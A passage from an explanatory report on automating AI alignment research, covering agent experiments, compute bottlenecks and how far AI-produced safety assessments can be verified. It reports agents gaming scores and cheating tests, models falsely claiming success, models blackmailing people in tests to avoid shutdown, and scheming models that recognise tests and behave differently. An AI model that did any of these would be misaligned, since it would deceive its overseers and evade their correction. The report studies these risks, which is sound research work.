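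This evidence comes from two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own approaches, so they may have been hard to please. Some of the core team, including Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they could not simply report failure.

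A weak set-up could also have caused the failures, so the team repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement. But it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and leaving little for testing the best one properly.

Other companies' results fit the same pattern. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest, but the components of the winning solutions all resembled methods already in the literature. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol needed only a brief prompt to find training settings,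 choose GPUs and run the training of another OpenAI model. OpenAI claimed this saved its researchers several weeks. The work was useful, but it mostly involved carrying out a known procedure.

### Is the limit moving to the design of evaluations?

The four main projects offer a test of Wen and colleagues' claim that the bottleneck is moving from ideas to designing evaluations. The table lists what limited each project.

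| Project | What people provided | What agents did | What limited the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Question, data and score | Ideas, code, experiments and analysis | Methods suited only some data, and agents could game the score |
| Ten known faults | Benchmarks, audits and checks | The same, plus a literature survey | How well the benchmarks represented each fault |
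| Matching SDPO | Task, baseline and score | The whole project | Finding a useful method, and making a known one work |
| Two unpublished papers | The question only | Literature, hypotheses and engineering | Designing strong tests and changing course |

The claim fits the two Anthropic studies well. Agents produced more than enough promising methods, but how useful these were depended on the tests. Agents that optimized for one benchmark found little that carried over, while those that had to improve on several did much better. Spending an extra week on better benchmarks would probably have helped more than searching for another week.

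The claim fits the other two projects poorly. Epoch's agents had a clear score and still could not find a good method. The agents in the Princeton experiment received largely correct criticism but could not use it to improve their research. Better evaluation would not have been enough in either case. The claim therefore seems to hold for problems where a known kind of method works and someone has to find the right version of it. It is unclear how much of alignment research consists of such problems. Chen and colleagues mention faults that are new or rare and have no benchmark yet, so agents have nothing to optimize.

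Agents could perhaps design the evaluations too, but this is one of the less well-defined parts of the work, and errors in it are hard to spot. *Aligning Autoresearch* introduced HackBench, a test of whether agents can find where an AI system has gamed its task, and current agents do not do this well enough. So people may have to keep doing the evaluation work for some time, even if agents take over the search for methods.

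These limits could change quickly. Most of the experiments used models whose developers have since released newer ones, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. The Princeton team did not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered the model's performance in Epoch's test.

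Agents can also speed up a company's work even if they fail at open-ended research. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of capabilities progress to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld had several plausible interpretations.

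Most of METR's evidence is about tasks with clear answers, and the research agents also did best on those tasks. Capabilities research has more such tasks than alignment research does, so for now the same agents probably speed up capabilities research more.

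## Would experiments and computing power set the pace?

If AI agents do most of the work in research, the supply of chips for experiments may limit its pace. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that the chips OpenAI uses to run its models could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. Epoch AI put OpenAI's total computing power in 2025 at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, with about half going to research and training. If OpenAI used the other half to run 20 million AI researchers, each would have the use of one chip for about an hour a day to run experiments.

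### What an experiment costs

An hour of chip time a day is enough for some alignment experiments but too little to be useful for others. The table uses a price of $2.50 per chip-hour from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI models choose experiments.

| Experiment | Computing power | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a fault out of a small model (Chen and colleagues) | 1 chip for half an hour | $1.25 |
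| One attempt at a TasteVal problem | 1 chip for up to 40 hours | $100 |
| Epoch's search for a new training method | 3,000 chip-hours | $7,500 |
| A large training run (invented numbers) | 10,000 chips for 60 days | $36 million |

Most of the alignment experiments described so far belong near the top of the table. Work on a company's best model can also be quick. In the trial on an early version of Opus 4.8, the agent completed almost one attempt an hour, because each attempt added only a short stage of training to an existing model. Auditing a finished model mostly means holding many conversations with it, which takes far less computing power than training it.

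Other questions need a full training run. To find out whether a change early in training makes the finished model more honest, a developer has to train the model both with and without the change. Testing a smaller model instead works only if the effect carries over to the large one, and Anthropic's failed trial on Sonnet 4 shows that it may not. Small models may also lack the abilities that make a behaviour possible. For example, a model can't behave differently during tests if it can't tell when it is being tested.

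### Does computing power cap the speed of AI research?

Most of the debate on this question is about capabilities research, specifically whether AI systems that improve AI algorithms could keep accelerating progress without extra chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson, sets out both sides.

Sceptics argue that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments need chips. Clever agents can waste less computing power, but once the waste is gone, the number of chips limits them again. Meanwhile, the easy discoveries run out and each new one takes more experiments, so progress slows.

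Epoch AI made a version of this argument using the CES function, with AI labour as the plentiful input and computing power as the scarce one. Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so Epoch cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It concluded that an acceleration would fade before AI software became ten times more efficient.

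Davidson calculated how much faster progress could get at different elasticities if labour were unlimited and the number of chips stayed the same. These figures weight labour and computing power equally.

| Elasticity | Maximum speed of progress, compared with today |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 (close to the manufacturing estimate) | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
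| 1 | No maximum |

Davidson thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, largely because the lower ceilings seem implausible. Unlimited brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early and improve every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so estimates from manufacturing may be too low. This argument depends on Davidson's guess about what unlimited brilliant researchers could do, which drew on conversations with AI researchers.

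More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. Sceptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can run fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, but algorithms have kept improving.

Some evidence supports the sceptics' reply. A team at the University of Chicago, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of computing power to develop and validate. Researchers could not find them in small models and then scale them up. If that remains true, agents limited to small experiments would miss the most valuable ideas. But Epoch AI has also called the evidence for this kind of bottleneck shaky, and thinks automated researchers might find ways around it.

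The two sides disagree more about the later stages of the speed-up than about the early ones. With a hundred times as much labour and the same chips, progress would be 6 times faster at an elasticity of 0.83 and 10 times faster at an elasticity of 1. With 100,000 times as much labour, it would be 20 and 316 times faster, respectively. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

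### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies directly. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They estimated how much more computing power per employee these companies used when wages rose relative to the price of computing power.

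One of their two analyses assumes that research depends on the total computing power available. In that analysis, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee, an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, a shortage of chips would not cap progress.

The other analysis assumes that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Its estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

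Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power while computation got cheaper and large experiments got more expensive. The answers differ because this growing share suggests an elasticity above one when compared with the falling price of computation, but below one when compared with the rising price of large experiments.

Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, even though the second analysis is about that number. Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the higher elasticity fell below one, from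 2.58 to 0.89.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which both researchers later co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That is very different from the ratio Whitfill and Wu assumed, although the two figures may define research differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort their findings if the true ratio stayed constant, but it may have changed.

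Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and see how much each team achieves. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

### How far can better experiments stretch the chips?

TasteVal tests one part of Davidson's argument directly. An AI model or a human expert proposed experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them, so the proposer's coding skills didn't affect the results. The eight problems came from AI research and included making a model resist prompts designed to mislead it. If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model had a "compute multiplier" of 2.

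The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 compared with the best human attempt at each problem, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is good evidence that choosing experiments well can make up for having fewer chips. However, the models have improved more slowly at beating the experts' results, with their final scores after the full 40 hours, relative to the experts', doubling only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI judge classify 540 final submissions by how new their methods were, and it found none with a component that was missing from the existing literature. The sceptics could therefore still be right that agents will make experiments efficient and then run out of easy improvements.

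The problems also came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the multipliers roughly halved, although with so few problems this could be chance. Alignment researchers often lack a reliable score too, because they have only proxies to work with.

Agents could save more computing power by predicting results instead of running experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the scores of earlier ones, and asked them to predict the next score. Models have already closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a baseline that guesses the score will stay the same and the best accuracy that random variation between runs allows.

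### Forecasts that include computing power

Several forecasters now include computing power for experiments in their models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) multiplies the number of experiments a company can run by its research taste, so doubling either has the same effect. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the TasteVal growth rate into this model, the share of simulations in which better taste alone made progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as at choosing experiments.

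Other forecasts depend more on the growing supply of chips. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032 if computing power and algorithms keep growing at current rates. The forecast does not require AI to have superhuman research taste.

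Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff only if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. Reported gains since coding agents appeared imply an increase of about 9% per point, though the figure seems to be rising. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that the calculation omits the benefit of better-chosen experiments. Including it would take a fully automated lab past the threshold for most plausible values, but a lab that still spent a third of its research budget on people would pass it only under favourable assumptions.

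The supply of chips is growing quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year. Any limit that chips set on research therefore keeps rising as long as companies can pay for more.

The growth also makes it hard to tell whether chips are the bottleneck now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had grown too. According to Globaia's summary of METR's review, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the doubling in Anthropic's pace of capabilities progress. So AI labour probably speeds up research today, but a doubling is compatible with every ceiling in Davidson's table, including the lowest.

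### Does alignment research need less computing power?

Computing power probably limits alignment research less than capabilities research, because much alignment research uses small models and theoretical work needs almost no computing power. In the CES function, the possible speedup depends heavily on the weight given to computing power. At an elasticity of 0.71, unlimited labour would make research about 6 times faster if that weight were 0.5, and over 300 times faster if it were 0.1. Nobody has measured the weight for alignment research, and the calculation ignores other scarce inputs, such as the time of people who can check results.

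Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is an exception. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers broke Claude 3 Sonnet's internal activity into millions of "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They thought they had found only a small fraction of the features. Finding all of them with the same method would have taken much more computing power than it took to train the model.

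Automation could also greatly increase the computing power used in alignment research that now needs little of it. A person who thinks for a week and then runs one small experiment uses very little chip time, while a team of agents that tests 150 ideas in two days keeps several chips in use. A company running thousands of such teams would have to choose between their experiments and other uses of the same chips.

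### How much do companies give to safety?

OpenAI made the best-known promise in 2023, when it pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both resigned. Fortune (2024), citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never kept the promise and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

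The terms of the promise were also vague. One person told Fortune that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year, as Quartz noted. The size of the promise also depends on which year's computing power the percentage refers to. A fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023 was equivalent to about 21,000 H100s. Two years later, the same amount was 1.2% of the company's total.

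Outsiders have little evidence of how companies currently divide computing power between safety and other research, since neither publications nor headcounts show this. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify companies' publications from their titles, but companies may publish safety work more readily than methods that give them a commercial advantage. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

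A company that gives safety research 1% of its computing power can run a huge number of small experiments but almost no large ones. At OpenAI in 2025, 1% was about 17,000 chips, enough for some 800,000 half-hour runs a day. A single run of the size in the table's last row would take up all of those chips for five weeks.

### Amount, duration and access

How long a run takes and who may use a model can both limit alignment research. People often describe these problems as a shortage of computing power, but more chips do not solve all of them.

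| What is scarce | Would twice as many chips help? | What else would help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total computing power | Yes | Better-chosen experiments, or a larger share for safety |
| Time for a single run | Only if the run can spread across more chips | Smaller models, or stopping runs early |
| Access to the newest model | No | Permission and secure places to work |

If each training run takes 60 days and depends on the result of the last, a company can do only six in a year, however many chips and agents it has. Forethought treats this as a separate obstacle, since training each new generation of AI could take months even after AI has automated the research. TasteVal's multipliers mostly concern this limit, because a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on one chip. Using two chips for half the time is usually worse than using one chip for the full time,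 because researchers get fewer chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment.

Even when experiments can run at the same time, someone has to divide up the work and combine the results. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that this could hold back automated research if the number of AI researchers grew faster than methods for coordinating them improved.

Limited access to a model can hold back research even inside the company that built it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model after early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI was using nearly as many chips as before, but fewer were available for research that needed its newest model.

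Researchers outside the companies have even less access. OpenAI says that alignment research requiring frontier models and a lot of computing power is often difficult for independent researchers. They can study models whose weights are public, but those results may not hold for a company's newest system. More chips would let them train larger models but not examine the one a company is about to release.

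These limits affect alignment and capabilities research differently. Capabilities researchers can often switch to another model when they lose access to the newest one, since a better training method is useful whichever model they find it on. Alignment researchers may need to know whether one particular model is safe, and the more dangerous it seems, the fewer people can work on it. They may also have to finish before the company releases the model. If a company releases a new model every two months, an experiment that takes two months won't finish until the next model is out.

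## Can anyone establish that the results are correct?

An experiment that finishes before a model's release helps only if people can trust its result. Even if the numbers are right, researchers may misinterpret them, and in alignment research that mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argued that automated research could give a company a large body of convincing evidence that it had found a way to align its next system when it had not. This could happen even if the agents doing the research made no attempt at sabotage. A company that looked for a way and found none would at least know that it had no solution.

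### The Institute's argument

In the plan they examine, people and a current AI agent study the next agent and produce an overall safety assessment, which might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. The assessment estimates how likely the next agent is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the next agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

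The estimate has to be calibrated as well as low. If a company estimates that each of a hundred agents has a 1% chance of scheming, about one of them should turn out to be scheming. The assessment must also cover whether people will be able to check the new agent's research. The next assessment will depend on that research, so mistakes can build up. If each assessment independently had a 95% chance of being right (an invented figure), ten in a row would all be right only about 60% of the time.

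The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can safely measure the alignment of a powerful AI system directly, so researchers have to use alignment proxies.
2. Working out what a proxy shows about the real system is a fuzzy task.
3. On some of these tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong.
4. Mistakes are harder to spot in research by AI agents than in research by people.

If all four hold, automated research will contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, and the safety assessments based on it will be too confident.

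The premise about proxies is hard to dispute for any system that could cause a catastrophe, and the need for fuzzy judgement follows from it. Suppose researchers train a small model to deceive people, then build a detector that catches it 95% of the time. Anyone with the model can confirm that rate. But someone also has to judge whether the detector would work on a larger model that had learned to deceive by itself, and no experiment on the small model can settle that.

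The evidence that human judgement is flawed comes mainly from the history of science, in which whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas or spent years on bad ones. Physicists eventually gave up the aether because they could keep testing their ideas. Psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to test, have corrected their mistakes less reliably. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, since an over-optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned agent before anyone found the error. This history is good evidence that experts can be wrong together for a long time, but we can't estimate from it how often alignment researchers misjudge a proxy, and the strength of the argument depends on that rate.

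### Why mistakes by AI may be harder to spot

Training could make agents' mistakes harder to find. Developers reward agents for research that people approve of, which discourages the errors people notice but not the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, half of them noticeable and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the noticeable ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 50 errors and miss 50. If training then removes four-fifths of the noticeable errors and none of the subtle ones, reviewers find 14 and miss 46. The agent now seems more than three times as reliable, but almost as many errors get through as before. These numbers are invented, and training might reduce subtle errors too, but developers can't tell from approval alone whether it does.

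Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, because no person would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test of scheming as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. This is easy to fix once someone notices it. But models can recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model could also recognise a test from details that no human reviewer would check.

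So far, people have mostly chosen the measures that agents try to improve. If agents start designing the measures too, a hidden flaw in a measure will affect every later project that uses it. Methods for aligning systems far more capable than people might also depend on concepts that people cannot understand, in which case reviewers could not find the errors however long they looked.

Most of this is prediction. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures clearly show that agents produce misleading work, but we can infer little from them about whether AI errors are harder to find than human ones. The Institute's team accepts that many such errors are fairly easy to catch at present.

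People might also respond by trusting AI-written research less. If a company gave each paper by an agent a hundredth of the weight it gives a trusted colleague's paper, bad papers would waste a lot of computing power but mislead hardly anyone. This works only if the errors in different papers are unrelated, because thousands of papers that share one mistake can still make the company confident in a wrong conclusion.

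### Ten tests and one shared assumption

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a shared mistake matters. Suppose a safe model passes a certain kind of test with probability 0.9 and a scheming model passes with probability 0.3. A safe model is three times as likely to pass, so each pass triples the odds that the model is safe. If the odds start even and the tests are independent, ten passes raise them to 3^10, or 59,049 to 1.

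Now suppose all ten tests rest on one assumption, for instance that the model cannot tell when someone is testing it. There is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and in that case a scheming model behaves itself during tests and passes as often as a safe one. The probabilities of ten passes are:

Safe model: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

Scheming model: 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.035

With the same test results, the chance that the model is scheming has risen from 1 in 59,050 to about 1 in 11.

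For n tests and a probability p that the assumption is false, the odds are

1 / (p + (1 − p)/3^n)

| Tests passed | Odds of safety if the tests are independent | Odds if they share the assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The odds can never exceed 1/p, where p is the chance that the tests' shared assumption is false, so after about five tests, more of the same add almost nothing. Studying the assumption would be far more useful. If researchers could cut p from 10% to 1%, the same ten passes would give odds of about 100 to 1. Using tests that rest on different assumptions would also help. Passing five tests that rest on one assumption and five that rest on an unrelated one would give odds of about 93 to 1, if each assumption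 has a 10% chance of being false.

The odds that the model is safe could also be worse than 10 to 1. A scheming model that recognises tests might pass every one, while a safe model still fails one in ten by accident. Ten passes would then give odds of only about 3.5 to 1.

This calculation is easy because we know the shared assumption and its probability. In a real assessment, people may not know they are making the assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the "persona selection model", roughly the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate.

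Errors in different papers can be linked because research teams share methods and reviewers share biases, which is true of human science too. Using copies of one AI model strengthens these links because the copies have the same weights and training data. The links can also change suddenly. For example, many papers might reasonably ignore the possibility that a model could manipulate its own training, known as gradient hacking. If the next model learned to do it, the conclusions of all those papers would fail at once.

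One remedy would be to base the assessment on a few key papers, which makes the links between them easier to trace. But if an agent picks the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes map which pieces of evidence depend on which others, and this might help with the links people know about. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how much of the original research they had preserved.

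### When the real test is too dangerous

In most fields, people eventually find out whether their results were correct. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the Institute's alignment team, discusses tasks that are "unsafe to verify", meaning that checking the result directly could cause a disaster.

Researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. A drug company learns most by giving a new drug to patients, but a bad drug would harm them before the company found out. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may not respond as a patient would.

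Developers who want economically useful AI have many options between those extremes. More direct feedback costs more and carries more legal risk, but it rarely endangers anyone outside the company. Even work that is hard to grade directly eventually affects something they can measure. A document about company culture may affect profits, and a good research idea should raise benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that it is usually safe to find out whether an AI is more capable, not that more capable AI is safe to build.

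This affects speed because developers can train agents on such feedback, even if it arrives late and rarely. Alignment researchers cannot release a misaligned superintelligence, watch what happens and correct the next version. They could train agents on human evaluations instead, but that would reward research for looking good to the evaluators. Griffin thinks automated alignment research has a chance of keeping up only if researchers can find tasks with reasonably safe and reasonably direct feedback. Without such tasks, it could fall behind even if alignment is solvable.

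When systems can do only limited damage, alignment researchers get direct feedback much as capabilities researchers do. Millions of people use such systems every day, and when a model flatters its users or cheats on programming tests, its developer finds out and can train the next one differently. This feedback is harder to get safely for systems that could cause irreversible harm, especially if they would behave well until they had a real opportunity to cause it. Lessons from earlier models may still apply to those systems, but confirming that directly would require giving them such an opportunity.

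### Starting with work that experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because much alignment research does not need the dangerous test. Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematics. The agents that did this work would later help automate conceptual research, which people cannot check in these ways.

Whether research is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense depends on how people can check it, not on how original it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Arguments about the nature of agency, or about which overall strategy will keep AI safe, usually do.

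Agents that are good at experiments could help with conceptual research by testing oversight methods on questions with known answers. Carlsmith suggests testing whether an AI system can help physicists who know little string theory to reproduce recent results in the field that were not in its training data. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people to spot them. Or they could ask AI systems to forecast the future of a small simulated civilisation, then run the simulation to check the forecasts.

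To judge an agent's papers, researchers also need evidence about the agent and how it produced them. Carlsmith compares this to a detective judging an alibi. A detailed, consistent alibi is reassuring partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one, but a superintelligent suspect would not. Researchers might train the agent on easy physics problems, then test it on harder ones they can still grade, to judge how far to trust it on problems they cannot grade. This gives good evidence about an honest agent but not about one that deliberately manipulates the results.

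The order makes sense, but it doesn't avoid the problem of assessing overall safety. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for the first automated researchers would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into a single judgement of risk, but is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without major conceptual advances. If they can't, they would need help from automated researchers to decide whether to trust such researchers.

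Experimental work also requires conceptual judgment. Several teams had good results with inoculation prompting before anyone showed that a confound could explain part of the effect. More experiments exposed the confound, which supports Carlsmith's view that people can evaluate experimental research. But someone first had to suspect that the original experiments measured the wrong thing. If an agent points out a missing explanation, people can test it, but if it reports that nothing is missing, they have nothing to test and can't easily tell whether it looked hard enough.

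### Does alignment look solvable?

Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* argues that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Its main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI agent puts a model in a tempting situation and another AI system judges how the model behaves. The model might be working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, for example, or facing shutdown unless it harms people. On this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too.

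Simple changes to training were often enough to reduce bad behaviour. Some earlier models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added a modest amount of training data aimed at such behaviour, and blackmail fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

The models may have learned to recognise the audits. Anthropic investigated this in Opus 4.5 and found a set of training data that was making the model much more aware of being tested. After the team removed it, the model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The calculation with ten tests supports this kind of check, because it examines an assumption that all the audits share. However, the check covers only one company's models and depends on how well the team can detect test awareness from a model's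 internal activity.

Leike also argues that human researchers only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. Because the model would work at a human level in their own field, they should be able to read and understand what it does. They could gain confidence in the most interesting results by having agents replicate them many times.

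Replication is good at exposing lucky results but much worse at exposing a wrong assumption, because every copy of the experiment will usually share it. Anthropic's team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite focusing its oversight research on them for much of 2025. Leike suspects that extra reasoning did not help on the fuzzy tasks for which the team had reliable answers. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from another internal Anthropic document, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but does not treat the problem as solved.

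Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the Institute's paper, replied in the comments under Leike's essay that science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. He said this would work less well if one model, or several closely related models, did most of a field's research. He added that people can't check only the fuzzy parts, because every stage involves small judgement calls.

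Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern, but expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time. When they found a recurring error, they could tell the agents to avoid it. Leike also thought that most small judgement calls do not matter much, which is probably true. This reply is a good one for errors that people recognise when they see them, but it does not help with errors that the evaluators would have made too.

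Some of the areas that Leike listed as measurable have also proved harder to measure reliably than they looked. In weak-to-strong supervision, for example, the score stayed useful only because people kept looking for ways agents had gamed it.

### Teaching agents to judge what people judge badly

If people judge some research unreliably, agents trained on their approval will learn the same mistakes. Researchers have two main ideas for avoiding this, and Bowkis and colleagues think neither is ready.

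The simpler idea is to train agents on related tasks that people can grade. For example, researchers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it also becomes good at designing new ones. This might work, because an agent that predicts well may have learned what drives a model's behaviour. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict something else. Researchers would also struggle to confirm that the skill had carried over, since they would need to know which of the agent's new tests were good.

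The Institute's team is not convinced by the argument, sometimes made by optimists, that models trained heavily on mathematics and code are also good at fuzzy tasks such as writing. People are good at telling whether a text is well written, so developers can train models directly on that judgement, and nothing has to carry over from mathematics. It would be more convincing if a model did well at tasks that neither its trainers nor its training data had handled reliably.

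The other idea is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge the work of AI. In one version, called debate, two agents argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. One sets out an argument, the other attacks the step it considers weakest, and they break that step into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can decide, so the judge never has to follow the whole argument. Debate suits reasoning that resembles a proof, in which a single false step defeats the conclusion.

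An overall safety assessment is different because it combines many uncertain pieces of evidence. In the example with the shared assumption, one pass on its own multiplies the odds of safety by 2.5, which already allows for the chance that the assumption is false. A debater could correctly defend that figure for each of the ten tests. But a judge who accepted all ten figures and multiplied them would get odds of about 9,500 to 1, when the correct odds are 10 to 1. Debate might still be useful, because the opposing agent could point out the shared assumption. But that agent would first have to notice the assumption, and the judge would then have to decide how likely it was to be false.

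Breaking a question into parts also leaves some that need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed small model reveals about a large one. Experts may disagree about that however the debate is set up. Splitting the question is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is true in alignment research. Carlsmith similarly doubts that a huge team of ordinary crowd workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even after hearing AI systems debate it. Carlsmith adds that the first goal is only to evaluate research as good as the best human work, which should be much easier than evaluating research beyond it.

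Researchers could measure how serious these problems are by using tasks that experts can grade but non-experts cannot, and testing whether debate brings the non-experts' grades closer to the experts'. They could also give agents research questions whose answers came out after the agents' training data ended. Bowkis and colleagues further suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team uses its own agents to try to find them. There is little data so far on which kinds of error survive review, and the contest would provide some.

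### What a formal proof can guarantee

Formal verification avoids human judgement for part of the work. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and another person or an AI system proves that the program meets it. A small piece of software called a proof checker confirms every step, so it does not matter whether the author of the proof was careless or dishonest.

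Formal software verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The team automatically converted these tests into specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof that no input up to 64 megabytes would crash the libraries. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs, so the proof is a much stronger guarantee.

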